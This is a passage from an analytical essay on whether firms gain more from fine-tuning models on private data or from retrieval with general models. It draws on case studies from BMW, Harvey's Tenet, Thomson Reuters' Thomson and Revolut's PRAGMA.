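Reading had only a moderate advantage on a richer set of facts about 110 categories of animals and objects, and a minimal one for categories that the data barely described. A preliminary test on a made-up mathematical procedure also favoured reading, especially when there were few examples. That result is relevant to Nadella's argument because much of the tacit knowledge he wants in the weights is about how to do things.

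Lampinen and colleagues also closed the gap by having the model read the facts in its input and write out rephrasings, reversals and conclusions, then training it on those as well. In many cases the fine-tuned model came out ahead. Yang and colleagues similarly found that training on question-and-answer pairs beat retrieval. Fine-tuning on raw documents teaches facts poorly, but a firm that prepares the data well can do much better.

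The test closest to a real firm's conditions comes from the carmaker BMW. In *Assessment of RAG and Fine-Tuning for Industrial Question-Answering-Applications*, Sturm, Pichlmeier and colleagues (2026) tested four models from OpenAI and Meta on two closed collections, one of car manuals and one of internal tickets about vehicle defects, full of part numbers and abbreviations. They compared the models with no adaptation, with fine-tuning, with retrieval, and with fine-tuning and retrieval together. Retrieval consistently beat fine-tuning.

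They also estimated what each correct answer costs once people have to check the work:

C = (G + V + H(1 − R)(1 − S)) / (1 − R(1 − S))

Here G is the cost of generating an answer, V the cost of checking it, and H the cost of having a person do the task instead. S is the chance that the answer is right, and R is the chance that the user tries again after a wrong one. Rearranging the formula shows that the AI saves money only if S is greater than (G + V)/H. The BMW team assumed that a check costs $0.10 and a person's answer costs $1. At the prices they list, generating an answer with GPT-4o and retrieval cost about half a cent on the manuals and just over a cent on the tickets. A model therefore had to be right at least about one time in ten to be worth using. On the defect tickets, a model without adaptation cost $1.43 per solved question, more than the $1 for a person, and fine-tuning was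 about as expensive. Retrieval made each request more expensive because the model had more to read, but it saved enough human effort to be the cheapest option overall.

In the BMW tests, GPT-4o was clearly better than Meta's open-weight Llama models without adaptation. When the models could retrieve information from BMW's manuals, Llama 3.3 performed about as well as GPT-4o. BMW's data made a large difference without anyone training on it, but it also removed the reason to pay for GPT-4o. If this holds for other work, general models could do most of the valuable jobs while their makers earn little from them.

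The test favoured retrieval in one respect. GPT-4o, which also graded the answers, wrote each question from a single passage, so the retrieval system usually had just one passage to find. A credit memo draws on dozens of passages. *Generation-Augmented Generation* notes that the input has limited space for retrieved passages, and that a model may overlook or misread the relevant part of a long input. Lampinen and colleagues had the same problem and cut their largest datasets to an eighth of their size before putting them in the input. The two billion tokens in the bank's old memos would fill 2,000 inputs of a million tokens each.

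Knowledge that isn't in any one passage is harder to retrieve. A search can find what the bank wrote about one borrower's forecasts, but it can't easily find a habit of judgement that shows only across thousands of loan decisions. Training might pick that up, though there is little direct evidence. *Mapping Clinical Intent in Internet Hospitals* describes a tiny model, with 0.1 billion weights, that learned one hospital's rules for sorting patients' requests and beat two far larger models. But the larger models got no training on the hospital's data and no worked examples, and the paper's example of a local rule, about requests that mention refills, would fit in one line of a prompt. A fair test would give a current general model the written rules and a few hundred past decisions, then see whether training still adds anything.

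### A base that goes out of date

OpenAI has more data than almost anyone on how firms use fine-tuning, and it is ending its self-serve fine-tuning service. It opened the service in August 2023 and later reported that thousands of organisations had trained hundreds of thousands of models. When it let customers fine-tune GPT-4o, it promised to keep investing in customisation. In May 2026 it closed the service to new organisations, and on July 2 it closed it to those that hadn't run a tuned model in the previous 60 days. New training ends for everyone on January 6, 2027.

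Customers also can't keep the models they train for long, because OpenAI retires them along with the base models. It scheduled o4-mini, the only model it offered for reinforcement learning, to shut down on October 23, 2026, and GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini to follow on January 14, 2027. A customer who trains one of the GPT models just before the January training deadline will have little more than a week to use it, unless OpenAI agrees to sell dedicated capacity.

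OpenAI told developers by email that it was ending self-serve fine-tuning because newer models such as GPT-5.5 were "much better at following instructions and formats", prompting had become cheaper and faster, and it was seeing fewer uses that needed fine-tuning (quoted in Sawers, 2026, *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*).

In the forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, one developer guessed that OpenAI was doing so because it was short of computing power, and another user wondered whether it wanted to save money. The consultant Rinat Abdullin told his LinkedIn followers that fine-tuning works but takes too much time and money and carries too much risk, for suppliers as well as customers. He thought the same of the usual kind of retrieval. Laurie Voss of Arize, which sells tools for monitoring AI, said that a few firms with their own machine-learning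 teams, such as the coding companies Cursor and Cognition, were training more than ever, while everyone else worked on the prompts, tools and tests around the model.

OpenAI's reason is plausible, but OpenAI partly caused the fall in demand. Its *Model optimization* guide lists no tunable model newer than April 2025. By 2026, customers were choosing between an old model they could train and a much better one they couldn't, and many would have picked the better one even if training still worked well. People who expect general models to win predict this problem for specialised models, although here OpenAI's policy made it worse. Google and Anthropic were still offering managed fine-tuning through cloud services in May 2026, according to Sawers.

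According to the same guide, tuning lets customers train on more examples than fit in one request, keep sensitive examples out of every prompt, and save money by using shorter prompts or a smaller model. A better general model doesn't remove any of these advantages over prompting, though it may make some matter less.

A firm with an open-weight model doesn't face a supplier's shutdown date, and it can retrain when a better base model comes out. It then has to test whether its tuned model still beats the new base, which probably depends on what the training added. Training for house style and formatting is likely to lose its value first, since newer models can follow written instructions for those. A new general model won't contain information about how a bank's particular borrower behaved in the last recession, but the bank can supply that by retrieval. Retraining is therefore justified only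 for information that new models lack and that the bank can't easily put in the input.

### Work that mixes many skills

A credit analyst may have to read accounts in an unfamiliar layout, notice a strange clause in a lease, work out how a new tariff affects a supplier, and defend a credit memo to a sceptical committee. The bank's old memos can train a model to handle ordinary cases, but they contain few examples of unusual ones and none of events that haven't happened yet. If good pay goes mainly to people who can deal with all of this, a model with broad abilities should be worth more than one that excels at a single step.

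Tests in medicine offer some evidence for general models. *PsychiatryBench* compares them with MedGemma, a model trained on medical material. MedGemma averaged 78.5%, close to the 80.2% of the much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro, and beat nearly all the general models at assigning specific diagnoses. But it fell behind in open-ended work, scoring 82% on management plans and 88% on linked series of questions, while leading general models scored about 96%. *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* also found that medical models mostly failed to beat general ones. It cautions against concluding that medical training doesn't work, because the models also differed in size, age and overall ability.

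Specialised models have a cost advantage on narrow tasks. *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications* reports that the smallest MedGemma took 500 times less computing than the most expensive model in its comparison, and that medical training only slightly reduced MedGemma's general ability relative to models of the same size. That saving may justify a small loss of quality for a hospital that sorts millions of scans or a bank that checks millions of payments, but not for a bank that writes a few hundred large loans a year.

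Tests of whole products are harder to interpret. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), American physicians compared answers without knowing which system had written them. They rated OpenEvidence, a specialised clinical tool, above GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 on accuracy, usefulness, sourcing, ease of checking and completeness. An earlier study, which took its questions from a workplace version of ChatGPT, had found the general tools better on several measures. The later study took its questions from OpenEvidence's users, so each kind of tool did better on the questions that people already bring to it. Neither study separates the effect of specialist weights from that of good sources and search.

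### ChatGPT for Financial Services

On September 10, 2026, OpenAI began selling a product for bankers that connects its general model GPT-6 Astra to data from suppliers such as PitchBook, Crunchbase and LSEG (OpenAI, *Introducing ChatGPT for Financial Services*, 2026). OpenAI indexes and hosts this data itself, so a banker can click on a figure and see the passage it came from. Banks will also be able to use their existing subscriptions to services such as S&P Capital IQ, and can load their own templates for valuation models and research notes. The investment banks Morgan Stanley and Evercore helped design the product. Lucy (2026), in *OpenAI launches financial tool for Wall Street bankers*, suggested that it might threaten junior analysts' jobs.

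The product shows how a general model could take over work that Bloomberg thought needed a specialised model, BloombergGPT. It reads financial data at the moment of use, and customers get each new OpenAI model as it comes out, without retraining anything. Every eligible bank also gets the same built-in data, which may make all of them more productive but won't give any of them an advantage over the others.

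Besides using retrieval, OpenAI plans to post-train its models to find, interpret and use these datasets as the best analysts would. It says its work with partners will inform the training, but promises not to train on a customer's business data by default. So even a leading seller of general models thinks training for finance is worth paying for. If the training works, OpenAI will own the resulting model and rent it to any bank. A bank that wants its own specialist will then have to beat a general model already trained for finance.

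## What happens when a language model is trained for one profession

Law offers better evidence than finance on what training adds, because Harvey and Thomson Reuters published detailed accounts of training legal models in August 2026. Harvey sells AI software to law firms and companies' legal departments. Thomson Reuters owns large legal databases and the Reuters news agency. Each trained an open-weight general model for legal work and compared the result with the original. Both models improved, but it is much less clear that private data was the reason.

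Before it built Harvey Tenet, its first in-house model, Harvey worked with OpenAI in 2024 on a custom model for American case law, trained on the equivalent of 10 billion tokens. OpenAI reported that lawyers preferred the custom model's answers to GPT-4's 97% of the time. But court decisions are mostly public, and Harvey didn't get weights that it could run elsewhere. It later sent customers' work to general models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to The Next Web's *Harvey’s first in-house model for legal work is here*.

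### Grading without partial credit

Harvey's main test is its own Legal Agent Benchmark (LAB), which has more than 1,200 tasks in 24 areas of legal practice. Harvey keeps 120 tasks private for testing. In each task, an AI agent gets the files of an invented client and must produce finished work, such as a memo or a marked-up contract. In one task, the agent must write a report on "change of control" clauses, which can let the other side end a contract when a company is sold. The rubric for this task has 57 criteria covering nine legal issues, according to ClawdBytes (2026).

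Another model judges whether the work meets each criterion, and the task counts as done only if the work meets all of them. Harvey calls this all-pass grading. It argues that a report that finds eight of a deal's ten risks isn't 80% useful, because either of the missing two could change the price.

Suppose one model meets 56 of the 57 criteria on each of ten such tasks, while another meets all of them on two tasks and about half on the other eight. The first model meets 98% of the criteria but has an all-pass rate of zero, while the second meets about 60% and has an all-pass rate of 20%. A client might still prefer the first model if a lawyer will check its work.

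All-pass rates also exaggerate small differences between good models. The average LAB-style task has about 50 criteria. If a model had an independent 96% chance of meeting each one, it would meet all 50 about 13% of the time (0.96⁵⁰). At 97%, it would do so about 22% of the time. In practice, errors cluster in the harder tasks, so all-pass rates are somewhat higher. In Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026), the leading model met 96.3% of the criteria overall and met every criterion in 27.1% of the tasks.

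### How Harvey trained Tenet

Harvey started from Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, and trained it with the infrastructure company Fireworks AI. Harvey's *Tenet Research Preview* describes about 1,750 simulated matters (a matter is a client's case or deal). Harvey's own lawyers, and others hired through Mercor and Snorkel, invented disputes and case files and graded models' reasoning about them.

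A simulated matter has a request of about 50 words, phrased as a partner might put it to a junior lawyer, and a folder of documents with the legal issues scattered among them. It also has a rubric written by experts. The training then works as follows:

1. The model attempts the same task eight times. In each attempt it searches the files, reads them and drafts the work, which can take more than 1,000 turns.
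2. An older Moonshot model, Kimi 2.6, marks each finished piece of work against the rubric.
3. Software converts the marks into a reward. The reward combines the share of criteria met with the number of legal issues solved, and adds a bonus for perfect work.
4. The software compares each attempt with the average of its group of eight. If the average reward is 0.80, an attempt that earned 0.90 becomes a model to follow and one that earned 0.70 becomes something to avoid.
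5. After eight tasks, or 64 attempts, training adjusts the weights to make the better attempts more likely, and the updated model tries the next tasks.

Harvey also has the judge mark a group of attempts again when their scores are nearly tied, since random marking errors could otherwise determine which attempts the model learns from. Among similar attempts, shorter ones get a slightly higher reward. The training changed only a rank-64 adapter and ran for two months on about 150 Nvidia chips.

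This is the rubric-based reinforcement learning described in the first section, applied to much longer tasks. The model learns from the lawyers' expertise mainly through the criteria.

### How much of the gain came from training

Fireworks AI gives Tenet's scores beside those of the original Kimi K3.

| Test (%) | Kimi K3 | Tenet |
|---|---|---|
| LAB, all-pass | 10.8 | 19.7 |
| LAB Contracts, all-pass | 9.3 | 11.3 |
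| APEX Agents, corporate law | 58.8 | 74.0 |
| Redline Bench, contract negotiation | 49.3 | 55.5 |

Tenet came second on LAB and first on LAB Contracts. The contracts result is weak evidence because that test has only 50 private tasks, so two percentage points equal one task. The LAB gain is about 11 tasks out of 120, which is more convincing, though luck could still have played a part.

The LAB comparison also favours Tenet in some ways. Harvey designed the test and trained Tenet on tasks with the same structure, so some of the gain may come from practice on that kind of task. Harvey ran Tenet itself, with an extra software tool for declaring a task finished, but took Kimi K3's score from Vals AI.

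Mercor's APEX Agents and Crosby's Redline Bench are better tests of whether the training carries over, because Tenet had not seen either. Of the 15-point gain on APEX Agents, 6.5 points came from the training and 8.7 from the harness, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its work. Kimi K3 without the extra training scored 58.8% in Mercor's harness and 67.5% in Harvey's, which Harvey also used to run Tenet.

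The same harness raised Claude Fable 5's score by 7.7% and lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's by 4.2%, so it isn't better than Mercor's for every model. On Redline Bench, Harvey used Crosby's standard software, and Tenet gained 6.2 points. The training therefore seems to have added about six points on each outside test. This improvement can't come only from learning to score well with the judge Harvey used in training, because APEX Agents uses a Google model to grade the work.

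Tenet didn't learn much more law. On the hard questions in a test of professional reasoning from Scale AI, its score rose from 36.0% to 36.8%, which is within the margin of error. Its scores on older tests of legal knowledge stayed level. Harvey attributes the LAB gains to more detailed answers and better citations, so the training mostly changed how the model does the work. Tenet costs only slightly more to run than Kimi K3, at $5.92 per LAB task against $5.62.

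Another of Harvey's experiments fits this reading. Before a company buys another, its lawyers search the target's documents for risks. Harvey's version of this task involves up to 80 million tokens of documents, and no existing combination of model and harness met more than 43.8% of the criteria. Harvey then built a harness in which a lead agent can search the documents with code and hand parts of them to other agents. With GLM-5.2, another open-weight model, as the lead agent, the score was 46.1%. Training GLM-5.2 on its own most thorough attempts raised the score to 60.1%, largely because it learned to delegate more of the reading, which is a management skill more than a legal one.

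Harvey also trained GLM-5.2 on synthetic and public data to extract facts from up to 10,000 documents into a table. The trained model's answers scored 3.6 points higher than those of the strongest alternatives, and its citations scored 12.1 points higher, at about a tenth of the cost per table cell. The small specialist models in the previous section also did well on narrow, high-volume jobs like this one.

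### A model that studies one firm's files

Of Harvey's experiments, the one on a law firm's past work most resembles a bank training a model on its old credit memos. Lawyers often want to find an earlier matter similar to their current one. A general model that has no information about the firm must search the archive again for every question, so it keeps rereading the same folders.

Harvey and the company Engram trained Qwen3.8-27B, a model with 27 billion weights, on an archive of about 100 million tokens. The model explored the archive and wrote a million tokens of organised notes. They then trained it further on data it had generated, which put the archive's contents into its weights. Harvey calls the exploration and note-writing "study", and found that more study improved the answers and reduced the work needed for each query.

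The trained model met over 15% more of the criteria and used 58% fewer tokens on the tasks it completed. Harvey says the model performed competitively with leading general models while cutting the cost per query by 90%. It scored 190.8 rubric points per 100,000 tokens, against 129.3 for the most efficient general model and 37.2 for untrained models of its size.

This is much better evidence than Nadella offered for Land O'Lakes, but it too shows a small model only matching larger ones. The 90% saving applies to each query, so a firm would need enough queries to recover the cost of the study, and would have to repeat some of the study as new matters arrived.

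It is hard to tell how much of the benefit came from putting the archive in the weights, because the trained model also had its notes, which a firm could give to any general model. If Claude Opus 4.8 worked nearly as efficiently with the same notes, most of the benefit would come from good indexing. The archive was also synthetic, and invented files are probably tidier than a real firm's and can't contain what the firm's lawyers know but never wrote down.

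### Thomson

*Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues) describes a more ambitious project. Thomson Reuters worked with Imperial College London and the data company DatologyAI to turn Qwen3.5-397B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, into a general model that is especially good at law, tax and journalism. They changed all the model's weights, whereas Harvey trained an adapter, and added new knowledge as well as new habits.

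They first adjusted the model's answers on contested political topics to follow a publicly written constitution, a document setting out how an AI should behave. They then trained it further on 200 billion tokens selected from more than 19 trillion. About a third was Thomson Reuters' proprietary documents, a third was text that other models had written from those documents, and the rest was general material such as mathematics, code and web pages.

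Rewriting dense documents to read more like lessons is meant to make their facts easier to learn. In one example, a court ruling on prisoners who object to a transfer becomes a case study with the legal questions, the court's reasoning, and practice questions with answers.

For the next stage, Chen and colleagues had models read a document and write a question that it answers. The document serves as the answer key. The model being trained sees only the question and starts to reason, while a second model with access to the document gives it one hint at a time, for example by pointing out a missing consideration or a mistake. The result is a line of reasoning in the trained model's own words that leads to an answer the document supports. No lawyer takes part in this stage, although lawyers or judges wrote the source material. This is a cheap way to use an archive, provided that the archive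 contains authoritative answers. A bank's old memos might not, since some of the loans recommended in them will have defaulted.

The last stage was reinforcement learning, which included long research tasks that rewarded the model for accurate citations. The table compares the original model, the finished Thomson and Claude Opus 4.8, which had the best overall average in the comparison.

| Test (%) | Qwen3.5-397B | Thomson | Claude Opus 4.8 |
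|---|---|---|---|
| Overall average | 73.0 | 78.5 | 79.5 |
| Legal average | 73.3 | 78.4 | 78.3 |
| Tax average | 81.9 | 85.1 | 86.3 |
| Journalism | 77.2 | 80.9 | 82.3 |
| Long documents | 53.0 | 75.3 | 75.2 |
| Political neutrality | 51.5 | 97.3 | 82.8 |
| Factuality | 76.2 | 73.7 | 71.4 |
| Coding | 43.9 | 39.9 | 57.4 |

The overall average overstates the effect of the professional training. Gains in political neutrality and on long documents account for just over half of the 5.5-point rise, and neither has much to do with legal records. The model reached 74.6% on long documents after the political adjustment, before it trained on any proprietary text.

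The legal gain is better evidence. The political adjustment alone slightly lowered the legal average, to 72.7%, so the later stages produced the rise to 78.4%. Scores rose on all ten legal tests, with the largest gain on Harvey's LAB, from 70.6% to 85.7%. The LAB figures must be scores for individual criteria, since no model completes nearly that share of whole tasks.

But newer general models had reached much the same level without this training. In the same tests, GLM-5.2 had a legal average of 78.1%, and Kimi K3 scored 83.7% on LAB. Chen and colleagues say their method made up for as much as seven months of progress by the leading AI companies. That is impressive for a team of fewer than 40 people, but it also suggests how soon a specialised model's lead can disappear if its owner doesn't retrain from a newer base model.

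### How Thomson limits forgetting

Google had limited forgetting partly by starting from an unfinished version of Gemini. Chen and colleagues started from the finished Qwen model because they wanted to keep the skills Alibaba had already trained into it. They then had to restore abilities that their own training had weakened.

The general material in the training mix helped, but the most important repair was model merging. They took the weights from before and after the continued training and averaged them:

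W = (1 − m) × W_before + m × W_after

Here m is the share given to the newly trained weights. If training changed a weight from 1.0 to 2.0 and m is 0.3, the merged weight is 1.3. With a suitable m, the merged model recovered most of its lost general ability and kept enough of the new knowledge to be useful.

Chen and colleagues tried gentler training, using low-rank adaptation, smaller adjustments and shorter runs. Each reduced the forgetting, but the model also learned less about its new field. After the later stages, none of these versions did better than a model that had skipped the continued training altogether. Training hard and then keeping only a modest share of the change worked better on both general and professional tests. This is surprising given the usual advice to make small changes, and it may be the most useful finding for other firms.

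After merging, they mainly used direct preference optimisation rather than a separate round of supervised fine-tuning, which they had found tends to cause rapid forgetting. Direct preference optimisation gives the model two answers to the same question and makes the better one more likely relative to the worse one. They added a small amount of ordinary imitation to keep the better answer from becoming less likely. Many of the answer pairs covered mathematics, science and other general subjects that earlier stages had weakened. They tracked general ability throughout on a reduced set of public tests to catch losses early.

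These measures mostly worked. Chen and colleagues report mild forgetting only in coding, but Thomson also lost 2.5 points on factuality and 6.4 on a test of robustness. The coding loss may not matter to a tax adviser, but it could matter more as legal agents start to search and sort documents by writing code, as Harvey's lead agent does.

### What the expert preference tests compare

Chen and colleagues also asked subject experts to compare Thomson's answers with those of five systems from OpenAI and Anthropic, without knowing which was which. The experts rated more than 3,000 conversations. On legal questions, they preferred Thomson in 54–64% of comparisons and the other system in 26–33%, with the rest tied. The results were closer on general questions. For example, the experts preferred Thomson to GPT-5.6 Terra in 43% of comparisons and GPT-5.6 Terra in 40%.

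The legal result is weaker evidence for the value of training than it looks, because Thomson could search Thomson Reuters' legal databases and recent Reuters news, while its rivals had only the open web. Chen and colleagues say they were comparing whole systems. That is fair for a customer choosing between those products, but it doesn't show whether Opus 4.8 would have done just as well with the same databases.

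In the automated tests, every model had the same legal research tools. Opus 4.8, the best general model, scored 90.8%, and Thomson scored 88.9%. The untrained Qwen scored 87.3%, so training added 1.6 points. Experts therefore probably preferred Thomson in good part because of what it could look up. That would make Thomson Reuters' private data valuable through retrieval, which is closer to Ellison's argument than to Nadella's.

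### Later scores

Since August, Harvey has removed some impossible criteria from LAB and Vals AI has improved the harness, so newer scores aren't comparable with Tenet's 19.7%. Vals AI's November results cover 44 models but not Tenet. Gemini 4 Argon leads with 27.1%, followed by two of Meta's Muse models on 25.0%, while the untrained Kimi K3 scores 12.9%. If Tenet kept its nine-point lead over Kimi K3, it would score about 22% and rank around sixth, but the changes to LAB make this only a rough guess.

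OpenAI's general models improved about as much between versions as Kimi K3 did through Harvey's training. On the November test, September's GPT-6 Astra scored 7.1% and November's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 16.3%. Tenet may not stay competitive on cost for long either, since Muse Ember, one of the Muse models, scored 25.0% at $0.12 per task.

Newer models don't always do better on this kind of work, though, so a law firm that waited for the next general model might not have got better results, depending on the developer. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 11.7%, slightly below Kimi K3, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored only 5.0% despite its strength elsewhere.

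General models have kept a lead on older tests of legal reasoning. In Chen and colleagues' own runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 84.3% on LegalBench, a collection of 162 short legal tasks, while Thomson scored 82.3%. By October, Vals AI's *LegalBench Leaderboard and Methodology* (2026) ranked three newer general models above Gemini 3.1 Pro.

OpenAI has also moved into law, launching Astra for Law in September 2026. Riley (2026), in *OpenAI launches Astra for Law, a GPT-6 configuration for legal research*, describes it as a version of OpenAI's general model set up for this work. It comes with a searchable index of legal material. In Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark*, the latest version of Astra for Law completed 20.8% of the tasks, compared with 15.0% for the ordinary GPT-6.2 Astra. So specialising still helps, even with a very strong general model. If OpenAI changed only the instructions,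 tools and search, this gain of about six points required no change to the model's weights.

That version of the test also gives no credit for work that contains a serious hallucination, even if it meets every criterion. Artificial Analysis added the rule because Harvey's studies found that hallucinations strongly affect which work lawyers prefer. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 met 96.0% of the criteria, more than Astra for Law's 94.4%, but its work averaged 1.68 serious hallucinations per task and it scored only 8.9%. Tenet's August results came from a version without this rule, so some of its completed tasks might not earn credit under it.

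Harvey still uses general models. It sends each task to whichever model suits the task, and in August it was still working to bring its research into production. OpenAI's *Harvey turns legal context into stronger drafts with GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes Harvey drafting legal documents with GPT-6 Astra a month after Harvey announced Tenet. Harvey still found a general model worth paying for, even though it had good reason to present Tenet as an important step.

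### Whose data made the difference

People who expect private data to earn the most can cite both models as evidence that specialising works. But the models support the claim about private data only if the improvement came from something that one organisation has and others can't get. That depends on whether the models learned from work that experts produced for training, from synthetic text or from real clients' files.

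Harvey trained Tenet on expert, synthetic and public data, and says it used no customer data. It calls the experts' work crucial but gives no results for a model trained without it, so the relative contributions of the lawyers' work and the synthetic data are unknown. A rival could hire lawyers through Mercor or Snorkel to write similar legal matters. OpenAI and Google could do the same and have far more money to spend on it.

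For Harvey, private data has mainly been an obstacle. In a May post on the model's forerunner, the company wrote that training models for law had been difficult in large part because legal data is private. Harvey invented data to train on instead. The better invented data works, the less a law firm's archive is worth for teaching a model general legal skills.

Thomson's case is closer to what Nadella has in mind, because Thomson Reuters did train on records it owns. The proprietary corpus includes decades of news, contracts, company filings, court decisions, statutes and guidance for practitioners. But anyone can read a statute, and a competitor could collect many of the court decisions and filings. The guidance for lawyers and the news archive are harder to replace, but the company sells access to much of this material, so it is quite unlike a law firm's confidential files.

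Some evidence suggests this material helped. Given the same later training, a merged model that had gone through strong continued training beat one that had skipped it, on both professional and general tests. But the continued training also included the general material, and some of the benefit may have come from how DatologyAI prepared the text. DatologyAI developed its recipe on small models, using public documents in place of the proprietary ones, and the recipe helped those models too. To find out what owning the records added, one would have to train a second full-size Thomson on public legal text prepared in the same way.

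Synthetic data makes the question harder, because the knowledge in it can come from very different sources. When a model rewrites Thomson Reuters' practitioner guidance as questions and answers, the result still contains knowledge from a private source. The mergers that lawyers and models invent for Tenet contain only what they already know about mergers. Both companies call their data synthetic, but only Thomson Reuters' kind depends on owning an archive.

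Neither case tests what a firm gains by training on its real clients' files. Harvey's invented law firm comes closest, and suggests that such training could make searches much cheaper. But a real firm often has to keep one client's papers away from lawyers who act for another, which is hard once one model has trained on every client's papers.

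## Models that banks train on their own customer records

A bank has to learn which customers will fail to repay from what its real customers did, whereas Harvey could pay lawyers to invent a merger. This makes payment records the hardest case for people who expect general models to do nearly everything. The records aren't on the public internet, and they are mostly amounts, dates and codes rather than sentences. Several financial companies now train models on them from scratch to predict outcomes such as default and fraud.

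A language model can read payments written out as text, but they take up a lot of space. *Your Spending Needs Attention* (Braithwaite, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2025) puts the amount, time and description of one payment at about 55 tokens, so an input of 2,048 tokens holds only about 37 payments. Signs of financial trouble can take hundreds of payments to show. Language models also split numbers into fragments, which obscures the size of the numbers.

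Giving the model the outcomes in its input is even harder. To judge one customer's risk, a model has to learn which of many earlier histories ended in default. Braithwaite and colleagues at Nubank, a Brazilian digital bank, had 203 million training examples, each labelled with whether the customer later fell behind on payments. No model's input could hold them all, and retrieving a few similar customers would leave out nearly all of the evidence, so training is the obvious way to use the rest.

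### How PRAGMA reads a customer's history

Revolut, a London-based financial app with more than 80 million retail customers, built the most ambitious published model of this type. It trained the model on payments, trades, messages it sent to customers, and customers' activity in the app (Ostroukhov, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2026, *PRAGMA*).

Suppose a customer pays €12.50 at a pharmacy on a Sunday evening. The software splits the record into fields and gives each one a key, a value and a time. The key is the name of the field, such as "amount" or "channel", and there are only about 60 of them. How the software handles the value depends on its type:

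- It sorts numbers into percentile buckets, so €12.50 becomes one token that also covers other payments of about that size.
- It gives each common category, such as the merchant code for pharmacies, a token of its own.
- It breaks free text, such as a payment description, into pieces of words, as a language model would.

The software records the hour, day of the week and day of the month of each event, because spending varies with the calendar. It also calculates the number of seconds, t, between each event and the customer's most recent one, and compresses it to 8 × ln(1 + t/8). An event one minute before the latest scores 17, one a day before scores 74 and one a year before scores 122. This keeps a minute distinct from an hour without giving year-old events extremely large values.

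One part of PRAGMA summarises each event separately. Another summarises the customer's profile, which includes the account type, region and date of first deposit. A third then combines the profile with up to 6,500 of the customer's most recent events.

PRAGMA learns by predicting hidden parts of customer records. During pre-training, the software hides about 15% of individual tokens, 10% of whole events, and 10% of keys with all their values. If the amount of a monthly rent payment is hidden, the model can work it out from the months before and after, and so learns what regular rent looks like. Nobody has to label the data. A chatbot's model, by contrast, predicts each token only from those before it, which suits writing better than judging a complete record.

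There are three versions, with 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion weights. The largest took about two weeks to train on 32 H100 chips, roughly a sixtieth of the chip-days that BloombergGPT needed on older chips.

Revolut can then adapt PRAGMA to a task in two ways. It can freeze the model and train a linear formula on the summaries the model produces, which takes a couple of minutes. Or it can use low-rank adaptation to train an adapter with 2–4% as many weights as the model, which takes 12 hours to a few days and usually works better.

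Accounts of the training data conflict. Ostroukhov and colleagues report 24 billion events from 26 million user records in 111 countries, collected over 25 months. Nebius, which supplied the computing, gives more than 40 billion events from 25 million users, and PYMNTS's *Revolut Skips OpenAI, Trains AI on 25 Million Customers* repeats those figures. NVIDIA, which helped build the model, gives a range of 24–40 billion events over about 28 months. The paper's figures are the ones to use, because the people who trained the model wrote it and describe how they selected the data. The higher count may include events they left out or come from a later version, but none of the companies explains the difference.

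### Results against Revolut's earlier systems

Ostroukhov and colleagues compared PRAGMA with the separate systems Revolut had built for each task. The last column of the table instead compares a pre-trained, 100-million-weight PRAGMA with an identical model trained only on the data for that one task.

| Task | Measure | 10 million weights | 1 billion weights | Gain from pre-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
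| Credit default | PR-AUC | +70.3% | +130.2% | +13.0% |
| Credit default | ROC-AUC | +6.2% | +12.4% | +1.6% |
| Fraud | Recall | +33.4% | +64.7% | +17.0% |
| Fraud | Precision | +0.3% | +16.7% | +8.0% |
| Product recommendation | Mean average precision | +10.6% | +40.5% | +10.3% |
| Opening a message about an unfinished credit application | PR-AUC | +76.6% | +79.4% | +18.6% |
| Recurring payments | F1 | +5.2% | +5.6% | +0.6% |
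| Whether a customer will be profitable | PR-AUC | −1.2% | +1.8% | +0.4% |

These are all relative gains because Revolut treats the actual scores as commercially sensitive. The largest is in PR-AUC, the area under the precision-recall curve. In a group of 1,000 borrowers, 30 of whom will default, a bank might flag the 50 that the model ranks as riskiest. If 15 of those 50 default, precision (the share of flagged borrowers who default) is 30%, and recall (the share of defaulters the bank flagged) is 50%. Flagging more people usually raises recall and lowers precision. PR-AUC is roughly the average precision across all levels of recall. In this example, a random ranking would score about 0.03 and a perfect one would score 1.

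A gain of 130% could therefore take PR-AUC from 0.10 to 0.23, which is useful, though most flagged customers would still be innocent. It could also mean a rise from 0.40 to 0.92, which would be extraordinary. The old system can't have scored above about 0.43, because the maximum PR-AUC is 1.

ROC-AUC is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen customer who repays. Guessing scores 0.5. An improvement of 12.4% could raise the score from 0.75 to 0.84. That sounds much less impressive than 130%, but both figures are for the same model on the same task.

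Revolut (2026) described the credit result as "2.3x higher accuracy", which is misleading because accuracy normally means the share of all predictions that are right. A model that predicted no defaults among those 1,000 borrowers would be 97% accurate. The company's claims of 65% more fraud caught and 17% greater precision do match the paper, as does its claimed 41% gain in product recommendations.

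The paper gives little detail about how the old systems worked, so it is hard to know how good they were. Those systems also learned from Revolut's own customer records, so the gains show that PRAGMA uses private data better than they did, but not how much that data is worth or how well a general model would have done.

Pre-training on everything also contributed only part of the gain over the old credit system. The version with 100 million weights beat that system by 98% on PR-AUC, and without pre-training it would still have beaten it by about 75% (1.98 ÷ 1.13 = 1.75). So most of the gain seems to come from letting a modern neural network read the raw events instead of statistics that analysts had chosen by hand. A shared model helps more clearly when a task has little data of its own, such as predicting who will open a message.

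There may be little left to learn on some tasks. *CADENCE* (2026), which describes a model for forecasting businesses' cash flow, notes that PRAGMA's gain on recurring payments is modest and barely changes when the model is made a hundred times larger.

### Why PRAGMA failed at money laundering

PRAGMA did far worse than Revolut's existing system at detecting money laundering. Its F0.5 score, which combines precision and recall but gives precision more weight, was 47.1% lower. If the existing system had scored 0.60, for example, PRAGMA would have scored about 0.32.

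PRAGMA processes one customer's history at a time, so it can't detect links between customers. If 30 people each receive €3,000 and send it to the same account the next day, each history looks fairly ordinary, and the crime shows only in the links between them. The old system included measures of how accounts connect. It was also trained on plenty of labelled examples, which left less for pre-training to add.

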